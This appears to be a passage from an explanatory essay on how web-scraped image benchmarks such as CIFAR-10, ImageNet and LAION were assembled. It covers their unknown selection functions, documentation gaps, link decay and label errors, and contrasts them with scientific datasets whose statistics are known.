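# Provenance and Bias in Web-Scraped Deep-Learning Benchmarks, Compared with Scientific Datasets of Known Statistics

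## What it means to know a dataset's statistics

Deep learning makes computer programs from examples. To get a program that tells cats from dogs, an engineer collects photographs of both, labels each one "cat" or "dog", and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The finished network is called a model. Many of the photographs researchers use come from web pages and search engines that nobody built for this purpose, and a dataset collected in bulk this way is called a scraped dataset. Physicists and astronomers also train models, but often on the output of a simulation or the readings of a calibrated instrument. They can usually say much more about how each example got into the data and what the data leave out.

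Researchers also use datasets to compare models, through benchmarks that each combine a fixed dataset with a scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four components: a learning problem, which specifies what to predict; a standard dataset, split into training data and test data; a metric; and a public leaderboard. The model learns from the training data, and researchers score it on the test data. The two must not overlap, or a model could do well by memorising. In MNIST, an early and famous benchmark, the input is a small grey image of a handwritten digit and the answer is a number from 0 to 9. Current methods get about 99.87% of the answers right.

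An example's label is the answer attached to it. Ground truth is the answer against which a prediction is scored, whether it comes from a simulator, an instrument or a person's judgement. The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for a labelled item, and adds in a note that this value need not match the real-world one. If an annotator labelled a photograph of a husky "wolf", then "wolf" is the ground truth for that photograph, and a model that answers "husky" is marked wrong.

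Every dataset has a generating process, the full chain of events that produced the examples, including selection and labelling. Provenance is the record of that chain: where each example and label came from, and what people did to it afterwards. This record may be missing, as part of it was for MNIST. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, recounts MNIST's history. Its makers started from an older collection in which the training digits came from two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. They mixed the two sources, then scaled and centred the digits. The exact procedure was lost for two decades, until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed it by matching images across the old and new collections.

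In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt tested his perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, on artificial images of the letters E and X, which he varied by rotation and other transformations. Because he made the data himself, he knew everything about them. But a researcher who makes up data can choose data that suit the algorithm. *Datasets* explains that using a well-known real dataset wards off the suspicion of having done so, which helps explain why the field relies on data whose origins it knows poorly. The chapter lists six roles for a dataset. It can supply real data for studying learning algorithms in general, represent the tasks of one field such as speech recognition, give a crude number for tracking progress, let people compare models, provide material for pre-training (a round of general training before a model learns its actual task), and serve as training data. Missing provenance does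 different damage in each role. An odd sample of photographs may be good enough for finding out which of two algorithms is better, but a product trained on the same photographs will reflect whatever is in them.

### From a population to a dataset

Start with a population, meaning all the items about which one wants to draw conclusions: every car, say, that a phone camera might meet on a street. Write $p_{\text{pop}}(x)$ for the share of the population that has properties $x$. The selection function $s(x)$ is the probability that an item with those properties ends up in the dataset. The distribution of the collected examples is then

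$$p_{\text{data}}(x) = \frac{s(x)\,p_{\text{pop}}(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $s$ over the population. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to one. Statisticians call the result a weighted distribution, an idea that *How to detect a biased sample using the Renyi divergence measure?* (2026) traces to Fisher in 1934 and, in its general form, to Rao in 1965. A simple case is length bias. If the chance of netting a fish grows in proportion to its length, a fish of 40 centimetres is twice as likely to turn up in the catch as one of 20, and the average catch is longer than the average fish.

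Multiplying $s$ by a constant does not change the formula's result, because $Z$ changes by the same factor. Even a tiny sample is therefore unbiased if every item had the same chance of being included. Anyone who knows $s$ can also correct for it by weighting each example by $1/s(x)$. This fails where $s$ is zero, because no weighting can restore items that could never have been included. For this reason, Rix, Hogg and colleagues (2021) argue in *Selection Functions in Astronomical Data Modeling* that astronomers must know the selection function even for objects that their catalogue does not contain. Otherwise they cannot distinguish a kind of star that does not exist from a kind that their telescope cannot see.

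Selection usually happens in stages, and the probabilities of passing each stage multiply. In astronomy, the telescope has to detect a source, which then has to pass the cuts a scientist applies to the catalogue. For a web photograph, the stages are roughly that somebody took the picture and uploaded it, a search engine ranked it high enough for some query, and a checker kept it.

Labelling adds a further random step. If $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that an item with properties $x$ receives label $y$, then

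$$p_{\text{data}}(x,y) = q(y\mid x)\,\frac{s(x)\,p_{\text{pop}}(x)}{Z}.$$

Measurement has the same structure. *A selection function toolbox for subsets of astronomical catalogues* (2021) treats every catalogued quantity as a probabilistic transformation of the true one, since no instrument is free of error. Human labels add a complication, because curators often discard ambiguous images on which the annotators disagree. Selection then depends on the labels as well as the image, so $s$ and $q$ no longer separate cleanly. Freiesleben and Zezulka list this filtering among the possible sampling biases of ImageNet, the best-known scraped image benchmark.

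Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that where the data concern people, there is no true distribution $p_{\text{pop}}$ to know, even as an idealisation. Suppose that among millions of loan records only three people share a certain favourable profile, and two of them defaulted. Two thirds is hard to defend as the true probability of default for that profile, because one more borrower would change it a lot. Höltgen and Williamson also trained models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, once on a single year of data and once on four years. For their tuned models, around 10% of the predictions shifted by at least 10%, although overall accuracy hardly changed. They propose that researchers name a finite population instead, and they prove a version of the standard learning guarantee that relies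 only on counting the possible draws from such a population.

The selection formula largely still holds under this objection if $p_{\text{pop}}(x)$ is read as a share of some named, finite collection and $s(x)$ as the fraction of those items that were included in the dataset. This reading requires naming the population, which is often left unnamed. Höltgen and Williamson also concede that a generating distribution can be a useful idealisation for gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators. Scientific simulators run on pseudo-random numbers, so the objection applies much more strongly to a scraped collection of portraits than to a set of simulated particle collisions.

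### Four states of knowledge

"Known statistics" can mean several things, depending on which parts of the process somebody can write down.

In the best case, anyone can calculate the probability of each example. For example, a program might pick one of two bell curves with equal chance, draw a number from it, and record the chosen curve as the label. If the curves are centred at 0 and 2 and both have a standard deviation of 1, no model can do better on average than guessing the curve by whether the number is above or below 1, which is right 84.1% of the time. Statisticians call a description that gives these probabilities a prescribed model. It makes a dataset almost unnecessary because, as *Datasets* points out, a perfect mathematical description of the process would let one work out an algorithm's performance without collecting any data.

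Most scientific simulators do not reach that standard. Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, describe a simulator as a program that takes in parameters $\theta$, draws a series of hidden internal values $z$ at random, and puts out data $x$. To get the probability of one particular output, one would have to add up every internal history that could have led to it:

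$$p(x\mid\theta) = \int p(x,z\mid\theta)\,dz.$$

An accurate simulation of a particle detector can have billions of hidden values, and finding the probability of a collision would mean integrating over all of them, which nobody can do. A physicist can simulate another million collisions, each correctly labeled because she chose what to simulate, but she cannot say how probable any one of them was. The ability to generate new data is valuable, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, contrasts it with ordinary machine learning, where the training set is usually fixed. But the physicist lacks the likelihood ratio, an example's probability under one class divided by its probability under another, which determines the best possible score.

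Astronomers do not generate the stars they study, but they know how their telescopes observe them. The chance that a star enters the catalogue of the Gaia space mission, called the selection function, depends in complicated ways on where the star is in the sky, because of the telescope's scanning pattern and because sources crowd together in some regions. Astronomers know both effects and can account for them. Where they have a more complete survey of a small area, they can check which of its stars the catalogue missed. Elsewhere, they reconstruct the selection function from their understanding of the experiment. Rix and colleagues did the full correction for about 100,000 presumed white dwarfs, the faint remains of burnt-out stars. The corrected distribution differed from the raw counts by orders of magnitude in density, and its peak moved by four magnitudes, a factor of about 40 in brightness.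 The raw sample was very unrepresentative, but this did little harm because they knew how it was biased.

Nobody can write down the selection process or the labelling process for a scraped dataset. ImageNet's candidate pictures came from search engines and the photo site Flickr, and no one recorded the probability that a given query would return a given photograph. A scraped dataset can also be curated, meaning that somebody chose, checked and labelled its examples by stated rules. ImageNet is both, because paid workers decided whether each scraped picture showed the intended category. This checking improves the labels, but it leaves the original selection as obscure as before and adds another stage of selection.

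These states describe what people know about a dataset, so they can change as people learn more or lose the documentation. One dataset can also combine more than one state. For example, a calibrated telescope can take an image that a volunteer then labels by judgment.

### A worked example: frontal views

Suppose a model recognises cars correctly in 95% of frontal views and 60% of all other views. In the population, half of the views are frontal. In the test set 90% are, perhaps because people who post pictures of cars like to show the front. The benchmark score is

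$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%,$$

while accuracy in the population is

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 77.5\%.$$

Under the selection function, a frontal view was nine times as likely to be included as any other view. The test images alone do not show this.

A bigger test set does not help. With 50,000 images, the usual 95% interval (a range built to contain the right value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the sampling) is 91.5% plus or minus about 0.24 points. The population figure is 14 points away, more than fifty times the half-width. The interval is correct for accuracy on an endless supply of photographs collected in the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that suffice for a test score to estimate such expected accuracy: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.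 All three can hold in the car example, but they concern only the distribution the test data came from, which may not be the one a user cares about.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, found an exact expression for the size of such errors. For a population of $N$ items, of which $n$ are recorded,

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

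Here $f = n/N$ is the fraction recorded, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between an item's value and whether it was recorded. The identity is algebraic and needs no assumption about randomness. In the car example, with a population of one million views, $f$ is 0.05, $\sigma$ is about 0.418, and a correlation of only 0.077 between the model being right about a view and that view being in the test set produces the whole 14-point gap. If the population has a billion views and the test set stays at 50,000, a correlation of 0.0024 is enough, which is too small for anyone to notice by looking through the pictures.

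Meng's own example was the 2016 US presidential election. Using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. He calculated that, with a correlation of that size, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share of the vote about as accurately as a true random sample of 400. He calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The identity assumes that the recorded values are correct, so it leaves out errors from wrong labels.

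Evaluators of language models have started to make a similar distinction. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards institute published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Because the wider universe is defined by its similarity to the benchmark's questions, the wider interval does not correct the skew if those questions came from a skewed source.

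### What "bias" can mean

Several different things go by the name of bias, and they come apart easily.

The statistical bias of an estimate is the difference between the average result of the procedure that produces it and the true value of the quantity being estimated. The same score can therefore be biased or unbiased, depending on what it is meant to estimate. The 91.5% score is an unbiased estimate for photographs gathered like the test set, but it is 14 points too high for the population.

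Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population it is taken to represent, such as 90% frontal views in the dataset when the population has 50%. It does not always bias a model's score. If the model had been equally accurate from every angle, the same test set would have given the right score, because $\rho$ would have been zero on average.

TIMIT, a speech dataset from the late 1980s, carefully documents its 630 speakers, most of whom worked for Texas Instruments. The speakers were 70% men, with 578 recorded as White and two as American Indian. The provenance is excellent, but two speakers are too few to estimate how well a system understands American Indian speakers. A dataset can represent groups unequally without being biased, however, because a faithful random sample will contain about 5% of a group that makes up 5% of the population. Evening out the numbers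 makes the dataset depart from the population, but that may well be the right decision, for instance to get a usable accuracy figure for the smaller group.

An association is stereotypical when a social group and an attribute appear together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose that, of 1,000 captioned photographs, 400 show women and 100 show kitchens. If the two were independent, about 40 photographs would show both. If 70 do, the association is 1.75 times what chance would give. *Datasets* instead reserves "biases" for incorrect associations, as when arrest records serve as a measure of crime, and "stereotypes" for associations that accurately reflect the world but are thought to result from social and historical prejudice. Telling these apart requires more than counting photographs. One would also have to know how many women in the population stand in kitchens,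 and how likely such a scene is to be photographed, posted and collected.

A model can also be more accurate for the group concerned when the data contain an association of this kind. The Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Nearly all the women and Black people in it fall below that line. A standard statistical model is right for about 85% of people overall, but for 91% of Black people and almost 93% of women, because "below" is nearly always the correct guess for them.

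## How scraped image benchmarks are assembled and documented

Writing down the selection function of a scraped dataset requires a probability for every stage at which images were dropped. The makers of the best-known image collections published most of their steps, so we can go through the stages in order and look for those probabilities.

### Tiny Images and CIFAR-10

In the late 2000s, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman at MIT wanted to know how many pictures a computer would need to store before it could recognise objects just by looking up the most similar one. The largest object dataset then available had 256 classes, and *80 million tiny images* describes how they built a far bigger one. They took their vocabulary from WordNet, a database of English that records, for example, that a frigate is a kind of ship. They sent all 75,846 of its non-abstract nouns to seven image search engines, including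 Google, Flickr and Altavista, and kept at most 3,000 images per word. After eight months they had 97,245,098 images. Removing blank images, and duplicates found under the same word, left 79,302,017 images for 75,062 words. They shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels and used the search word as its label.

The word list and the cap on pictures per word are both known. The list included every non-abstract noun, however common or obscure the thing it names, and no word could contribute more than 3,000 pictures, even if ten million were online. But the search engines returned pictures according to rankings that were not public. Nobody counted how many pictures of frigates, for example, were on the web at the time, so the share included in the dataset cannot be calculated.

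The direction of this selection bias is easier to identify than its size. Torralba and colleagues warn that their collection may not represent all natural images, because objects in web pictures tend to be centred and fairly large. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Dataset Augmentation*, attribute this to search engines, which often return a single centred object on a simple background because their users want a good picture of something. The search words were also unreliable as labels. Beyond roughly the hundredth result, only about 44% of the pictures matched their search word.

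CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up subset of Tiny Images. Researchers at the University of Toronto paid students to pick out 6,000 pictures for each of ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each student got one class and went through every picture found by searching for that word or a more specific one. For "ship", this included "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate". The students kept a picture if they would probably give the class name when asked what the main object was. They rejected line drawings and pictures with several equally prominent objects, but kept unusual viewpoints. They were told that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out. The researchers then checked every label themselves and removed near-duplicates.

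These rules favour pictures that are easy to name. The published account does not give the share of pictures the students rejected. The researchers later drew 5,000 images per class at random for training and left 1,000 for testing, so each image had a known five-in-six chance of being used for training. The random split makes the two sets comparable with each other, but it does not show how either relates to a wider population.

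The record of where the pictures came from is incomplete. On the datasets' home page, Alex Krizhevsky credits an outside researcher, Sivan Sabato, with the file that traces each picture in CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes, back to Tiny Images. According to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, the owners of Tiny Images retracted it because pictures gathered from the web may contain sensitive information. The repository still lists CIFAR-10.

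### ImageNet

ImageNet also started from WordNet, but its researchers searched for meanings instead of single words. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into a synset and gives each synset a short definition. The researchers sent all the synonyms in each synset to Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. They then added words from the parent category, so the queries for "whippet" also included "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate images per synset on average.

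Deng et al. (2009) then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to vote on whether each candidate image showed the intended thing, with several workers voting on each image. *ImageNet* reported 5,247 synsets and 3.2 million images at that point, or about 610 images per synset. If that average is comparable with the average number of candidates per synset, about one candidate in sixteen made it into the dataset.

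How the search engines selected pictures is as unclear here as it is for Tiny Images, but the workers' votes come closer to a measured probability. If nine out of ten workers accept a picture, an eleventh probably would too. With published votes, users could estimate this one stage of the selection function, at least for the pictures that reached the workers.

When researchers report a score "on ImageNet", they usually mean a smaller set made for an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Devopedia, an online reference site for software developers, lists its size as 1,000 synsets and 1.2 million training images. The organisers gathered the validation and test images separately, from Flickr and image search engines. Researchers usually report scores on the 50,000 validation images. These include 50 for each class, so a rare breed of dog counts as much towards the score as an everyday household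 object. This weighting is known exactly, but it doesn't reflect how often people encounter these things.

### LAION-400M and LAION-5B

Paying people to look at pictures limits how large a dataset can get. Later collections did without the workers and relied on text that already accompanied each picture. They depend on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and one that does the same for a text. In training, the networks learn to give an image and its own caption vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is the cosine similarity of the two vectors $u$ and $v$,

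$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. It searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI never released the pairs. LAION, a non-profit that relied on unpaid contributors, built the most common public substitutes.

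LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image that had alt-text, the description that browsers display when a picture fails to load and that screen readers read aloud. It then downloaded the pictures and dropped duplicates and any with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data. Finally, it ran CLIP on each image-text pair and removed those with a low cosine similarity. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) set the cut-off at 0.3 after inspecting examples, which left 413 million pairs. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered it to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. They started with about 50 billion images and ended with 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English captions.

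Nobody knows how likely a given web page was to enter Common Crawl, or how likely its author was to write alt-text. But the CLIP filter can be inspected, because OpenAI released the model, LAION published the cut-offs, and each pair in LAION-5B comes with its score. For an English pair that reached this stage, the selection function is 1 if the score is at least 0.28 and 0 if it is lower, so reweighting cannot recover the rejected pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which studies the same kind of filtering in the later DataComp collection, distinguishes the raw dataset from the filtered one. LAION did not save the raw dataset for LAION-5B, so studying the roughly 44 billion rejected pairs would require repeating the whole process, and many of the images have since disappeared from the web.

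A known rule can also be hard to interpret. Whether a wedding photograph scores 0.27 or 0.29 depends on what CLIP learned from OpenAI's unreleased pairs, so the unknown selection behind those pairs affects LAION's datasets. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge in the LAION-5B paper that their dataset inherits CLIP's flaws and biases. They used one of the smaller CLIP models because the larger ones were not yet available, and they expect that a larger model would have made fewer mistakes about which pairs to keep. Bai and colleagues had earlier found a related problem with a network trained on ImageNet. The web pictures it labelled most confidently were iconic and closely resembled pictures in its training set.

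### Choosing pictures by their text or by looking at them

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) searched LAION for ImageNet's classes. The resulting dataset, which they call LAIONet, is quite different from ImageNet, although ImageNet and LAION both come from the web.

To build LAIONet, Shirali and Hardt searched the captions of LAION-400M for the words of each of the 1,000 synsets in the contest version of ImageNet, and found 21 million matching image-caption pairs. Some matching words had the wrong meaning. "Puma", for example, belongs to the synset for cougar, but on the web it usually refers to a brand. They therefore used CLIP's text network to compare each caption with the synset's name and definition, and kept only captions with a similarity of at least 0.82, the highest cut-off that still covered most of the classes. They also dropped pictures that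 matched several classes, were tagged as unsafe, or contained the class name as written text. No person or program chose a picture because it looked like a good example of its class. The resulting dataset has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

Shirali and Hardt then tested models from four families, all trained on ImageNet, on the LAIONet images. Accuracy was 5 to 12 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own validation set, and most of the highly accurate models lost at least 10 points. These figures give every class the same weight, as ImageNet does. When they weighted the classes by how often they appear in LAIONet, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points. When they searched with a different text model in place of CLIP's, the drop was 10 to 15 points. When they kept only the 50 best-matching captions per class, models that did well on ImageNet still lost 7 to 10 points.

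One possible reason is that images within a class vary more in LAIONet than in ImageNet. To measure this, Shirali and Hardt took pairs of images from the same class and calculated the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. In almost two thirds of the classes, the LAIONet images were significantly less alike than the ImageNet images. The models also tended to do worse in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

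Their explanation of the difference rests on what the person or program doing the selecting can see. Write $Y$ for the class, $X$ for the image, $T$ for its text and $S=1$ for "selected". In LAIONet, the selection depends on the text alone. Once the text is known, learning that a picture was selected therefore tells you nothing more about the picture:

$$p(X \mid T, S=1) = p(X \mid T).$$

A short caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, which limits how much choosing by caption can distort the mix of photographs. Shirali and Hardt call the caption an information bottleneck. ImageNet's workers looked at the pictures, so that limit need not apply to ImageNet.

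Suppose that 100 photographs have the caption "our dog", and that 70 are clear close-ups while in the other 30 the dog is half hidden behind a sofa. Choosing by caption takes all 100. If workers then accept 95% of the close-ups and 40% of the others, about 66 or 67 close-ups and 12 half-hidden dogs remain, so close-ups make up 85% of the class instead of 70%. The class has become more uniform even though every accepted picture contains a dog.

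Shirali and Hardt support this account with three further tests. The first uses ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of ImageNet's test images that comes in three versions. On average, 73% of the workers who saw a picture had selected it for its class in one version, 85% in another and 93% in the third. The version with the least agreement was more varied within classes, similar to LAIONet. As agreement rose, the versions came closer to ImageNet.

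The second test used ImageNet-Captions, in which other researchers had recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's images. Most of these texts fit the image's class well, but some fit it poorly and matched many other synsets better. A search by text alone would have been unlikely to put those images in their assigned class.

The third test matched each recovered ImageNet text to the LAION picture with the closest caption. If text alone had determined what went into ImageNet, these pictures should have been about as varied as ImageNet's, but they were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes.

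The ImageNetV2 test is probably the most convincing of these. LAION and ImageNet differ in many ways besides the selection method, including the years and websites they draw on, while the three versions of ImageNetV2 differ mainly in how strict the workers were. But pictures on which workers disagree are also more likely to be wrongly labelled, and wrong labels make a class look more varied. LAIONet has the same weakness, because a caption can mention a dog that is not in the picture. Shirali and Hardt checked for this by having CLIP assign each picture to the class with the most similar text. CLIP's accuracy on LAIONet and ImageNet differed by only about 2%, which suggests that LAIONet's pictures mostly match their labels. The check is not entirely independent, since LAION also used CLIP to choose its pairs, and Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet.

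LAIONet is not selected purely by text, because LAION filters with CLIP, whose score depends on the picture. The picture therefore affects selection in LAIONet too, although Shirali and Hardt leave this link out of their diagram. If the CLIP filter favours typical pictures, as Bai and colleagues' experience would suggest, then the results of searching the unfiltered web would differ from ImageNet even more than LAIONet does. Shirali and Hardt advise choosing candidates by a short description when variety is wanted, but then nobody checks whether the picture shows what the description mentions.

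### A dataset made of links

LAION publishes a list of image web addresses with their captions, and each user downloads the images. This helps protect privacy, because a person who gets a picture deleted from a website also removes it from all future downloads of the dataset. The dataset also shrinks as images go offline. The LAION-5B paper does not guarantee that the images will remain available and says the collection is too big for LAION to archive.

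In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a copy of LAION-400M from September 2022, less than a year after the dataset's paper appeared. The copy has 375,689,394 pairs, or 90.7% of the original. In the audit *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (June 2026) sampled 1,004,277 links from LAION-5B and retrieved 464,161 images, or 46.2%. The rate was similar for English captions (45.4%) and captions in other languages (47.0%). These figures come from different collections, so they do not show how fast either one loses images, but anyone downloading LAION-5B now should expect a large part of it to be missing.

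Images are also selected by whether they remain on the web, and the probability that they do is unknown. Pictures on large, stable websites probably last longer than pictures from a small shop that has closed. Suppose half of the images that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues retrieved were taken outdoors. If nothing is known about the missing images, the outdoor share among all the sampled links could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the missing ones were taken outdoors, to 77%, if all of them were. If they had retrieved 90.7% of the images, the range would be only 45% to 55%. They give a margin of error of at most 0.51 percentage points for the shares they report on English-language pages, but that margin covers only random sampling error among pictures that were still available. The true values are unlikely to be near the extremes, but the audit cannot rule them out.

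Link decay also makes it harder to compare models. A team that trained on LAION-400M in 2022 and one that trained on it in 2026 did not use the same data, so missing images may account for part of any difference between their models.

The contents of LAION-5B, which LAION released in March 2022, also changed because LAION later replaced the dataset with a cleaned version. Schuhmann and colleagues had used CLIP to filter out illegal images, but warned that harmful ones were likely to get through. They recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in products without careful investigation. Developers nevertheless used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. In December 2023, LAION took the dataset offline after Stanford researchers reported that it included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues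 sampled the cleaned version, which LAION released in 2024.

By then the dataset had been public for about 21 months. Nobody could have looked through all 5.85 billion pairs before release, since at one picture per second this would take one person about 185 years. Outsiders found the material because LAION had published the list, and they could not have checked the 400 million pairs behind CLIP in the same way. Taking down a list does not delete the copies people have already downloaded or change the models already trained on them.

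### Datasheets and disclosure laws

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that datasets come with datasheets, as even simple electronic components do. A component's datasheet describes its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions for datasets cover the reasons for creating the dataset, its composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, and its uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They wanted people to write the answers by hand, because answering might lead them to change how they collect the data.

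Complete answers to several of the questions would describe most of the selection function. If the dataset is a sample, its makers should name the larger set, explain whether the sample is representative, and describe how they verified this. They should also give the sampling strategy, for example "deterministic, probabilistic with specific sampling probabilities".

LAION-5B has a candid datasheet of this kind. For the question about representativeness, it names Common Crawl as the larger set and gives the number of images before and after filtering, but does not assess whether the result is representative. For the question about sampling strategy, it describes the CLIP filter. The dataset's makers processed the pages between September 2021 and January 2022, but say it is impossible to know how far back the images go. A dataset can therefore have a completed datasheet and still have unknown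 statistics if its makers never measured them. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove a dataset's composition and that they did not design datasheets to track provenance.

Most datasets have much less documentation than this. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, took 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UC Irvine) and noted which items of information appeared on each dataset's download page.

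| Information on the download page | Share of the 100 datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have used the data | 95% |
| How the makers acquired the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning or labelling procedures | 39% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| A probabilistic model of the data | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues conclude that documentation concentrates on how to use a dataset and neglects how it was created. They looked only at the download pages, so some of the missing information may be in papers published elsewhere. Their results also suggest that repositories strongly influence what gets documented. Every Kaggle and OpenML page in the sample had summary statistics and no Hugging Face page did, probably because of the page templates more than the diligence of individual authors.

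Information can also get lost when people copy datasets from one site to another. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace training data to their origins, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in over 70% of cases and often listed the wrong one in the rest.

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes two laws that require companies to disclose what they train on. California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, whether they contain copyrighted or private material, and whether any are synthetic. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires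 a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The AI company xAI challenged the California law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

Both laws, as Orr describes them, apply to companies that build AI systems, so they would not require a research group to document a benchmark. They also require much less information than a datasheet. OpenAI's disclosure under the Californian law lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data from third parties, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Readers cannot use such a list to calculate any statistic of the training data or check whether it includes a particular photograph.

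More detailed summaries would not resolve Orr's main objection. He argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there, and that people need the reasons to contest the choices. Teams build datasets by trial and error, then document the process as a tidy sequence of steps, as though no other choice had been possible. One of his examples is web crawlers: the large AI companies run their own, and outsiders do not know how these find and prioritise pages. Research on crawlers suggests that their selection methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions.

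The cut-off of 0.3 for LAION-400M is a good example of what Orr means. It helped determine which pairs ended up in the dataset, but the paper justifies it in one short sentence that mentions only human inspection. A reader cannot tell which examples the researchers looked at, or what they would have lost or gained at 0.25. But LAION's case also suggests that Orr underrates the value of knowing a dataset's contents. LAION explained few of its choices, but it published the complete list of links, which allowed others to find the illegal material, build LAIONet and measure how many of the images had disappeared. The disclosure laws do not require an explanation of such choices or a complete list of links.

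## What the labels mean and how often they are wrong

Outsiders can use a complete list of links to check which photographs a dataset contains, but not whether the labels are right. Several teams have re-examined ImageNet's images, mostly the 50,000 in the validation set. Their estimates of the share of wrong labels range from about 6% to about 16%, partly because they used different methods and partly because they disagree about what counts as wrong.

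### Four faults

The simplest fault is a label that names something absent from the picture. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph labelled "pier" in ImageNet that contains a suspension bridge near a cliff. "Suspension bridge" is also one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a model that correctly gives that answer is marked wrong.

Other labels are correct but incomplete. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least eleven other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. ImageNet's standard scoring accepts one answer per image, so "printer" counts as a mistake. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) argues that such scoring underestimates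 what models can recognise.

Some pictures show nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a Denison barb, a fish, that is labelled "electric ray". Any class a model chooses for this picture is wrong, but "electric ray" is scored as correct.

Finally, classes can overlap. ImageNet has a class "sunglasses" and another called "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for focusing the sun's rays to start a fire. But the pictures collected for both classes show sunglasses, so a model can't reliably predict which of the two labels a picture has. "Laptop" and "notebook" have the same problem.

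Only the bridge and the barb have label errors, meaning labels that name something not in the image. The label on the computer mouse is correct, and so is "sunglasses" on a pair of sunglasses.

### Labels that describe the search

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the workers who checked ImageNet's search results only had to validate one proposed label per image, the class used in the search, rather than pick the best of several. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) show an error this can cause, a picture of a feather boa labeled "quill". The label looks plausible to a worker who sees only the word "quill" and something feathery, but few people would choose it if "feather boa" were also on the list.

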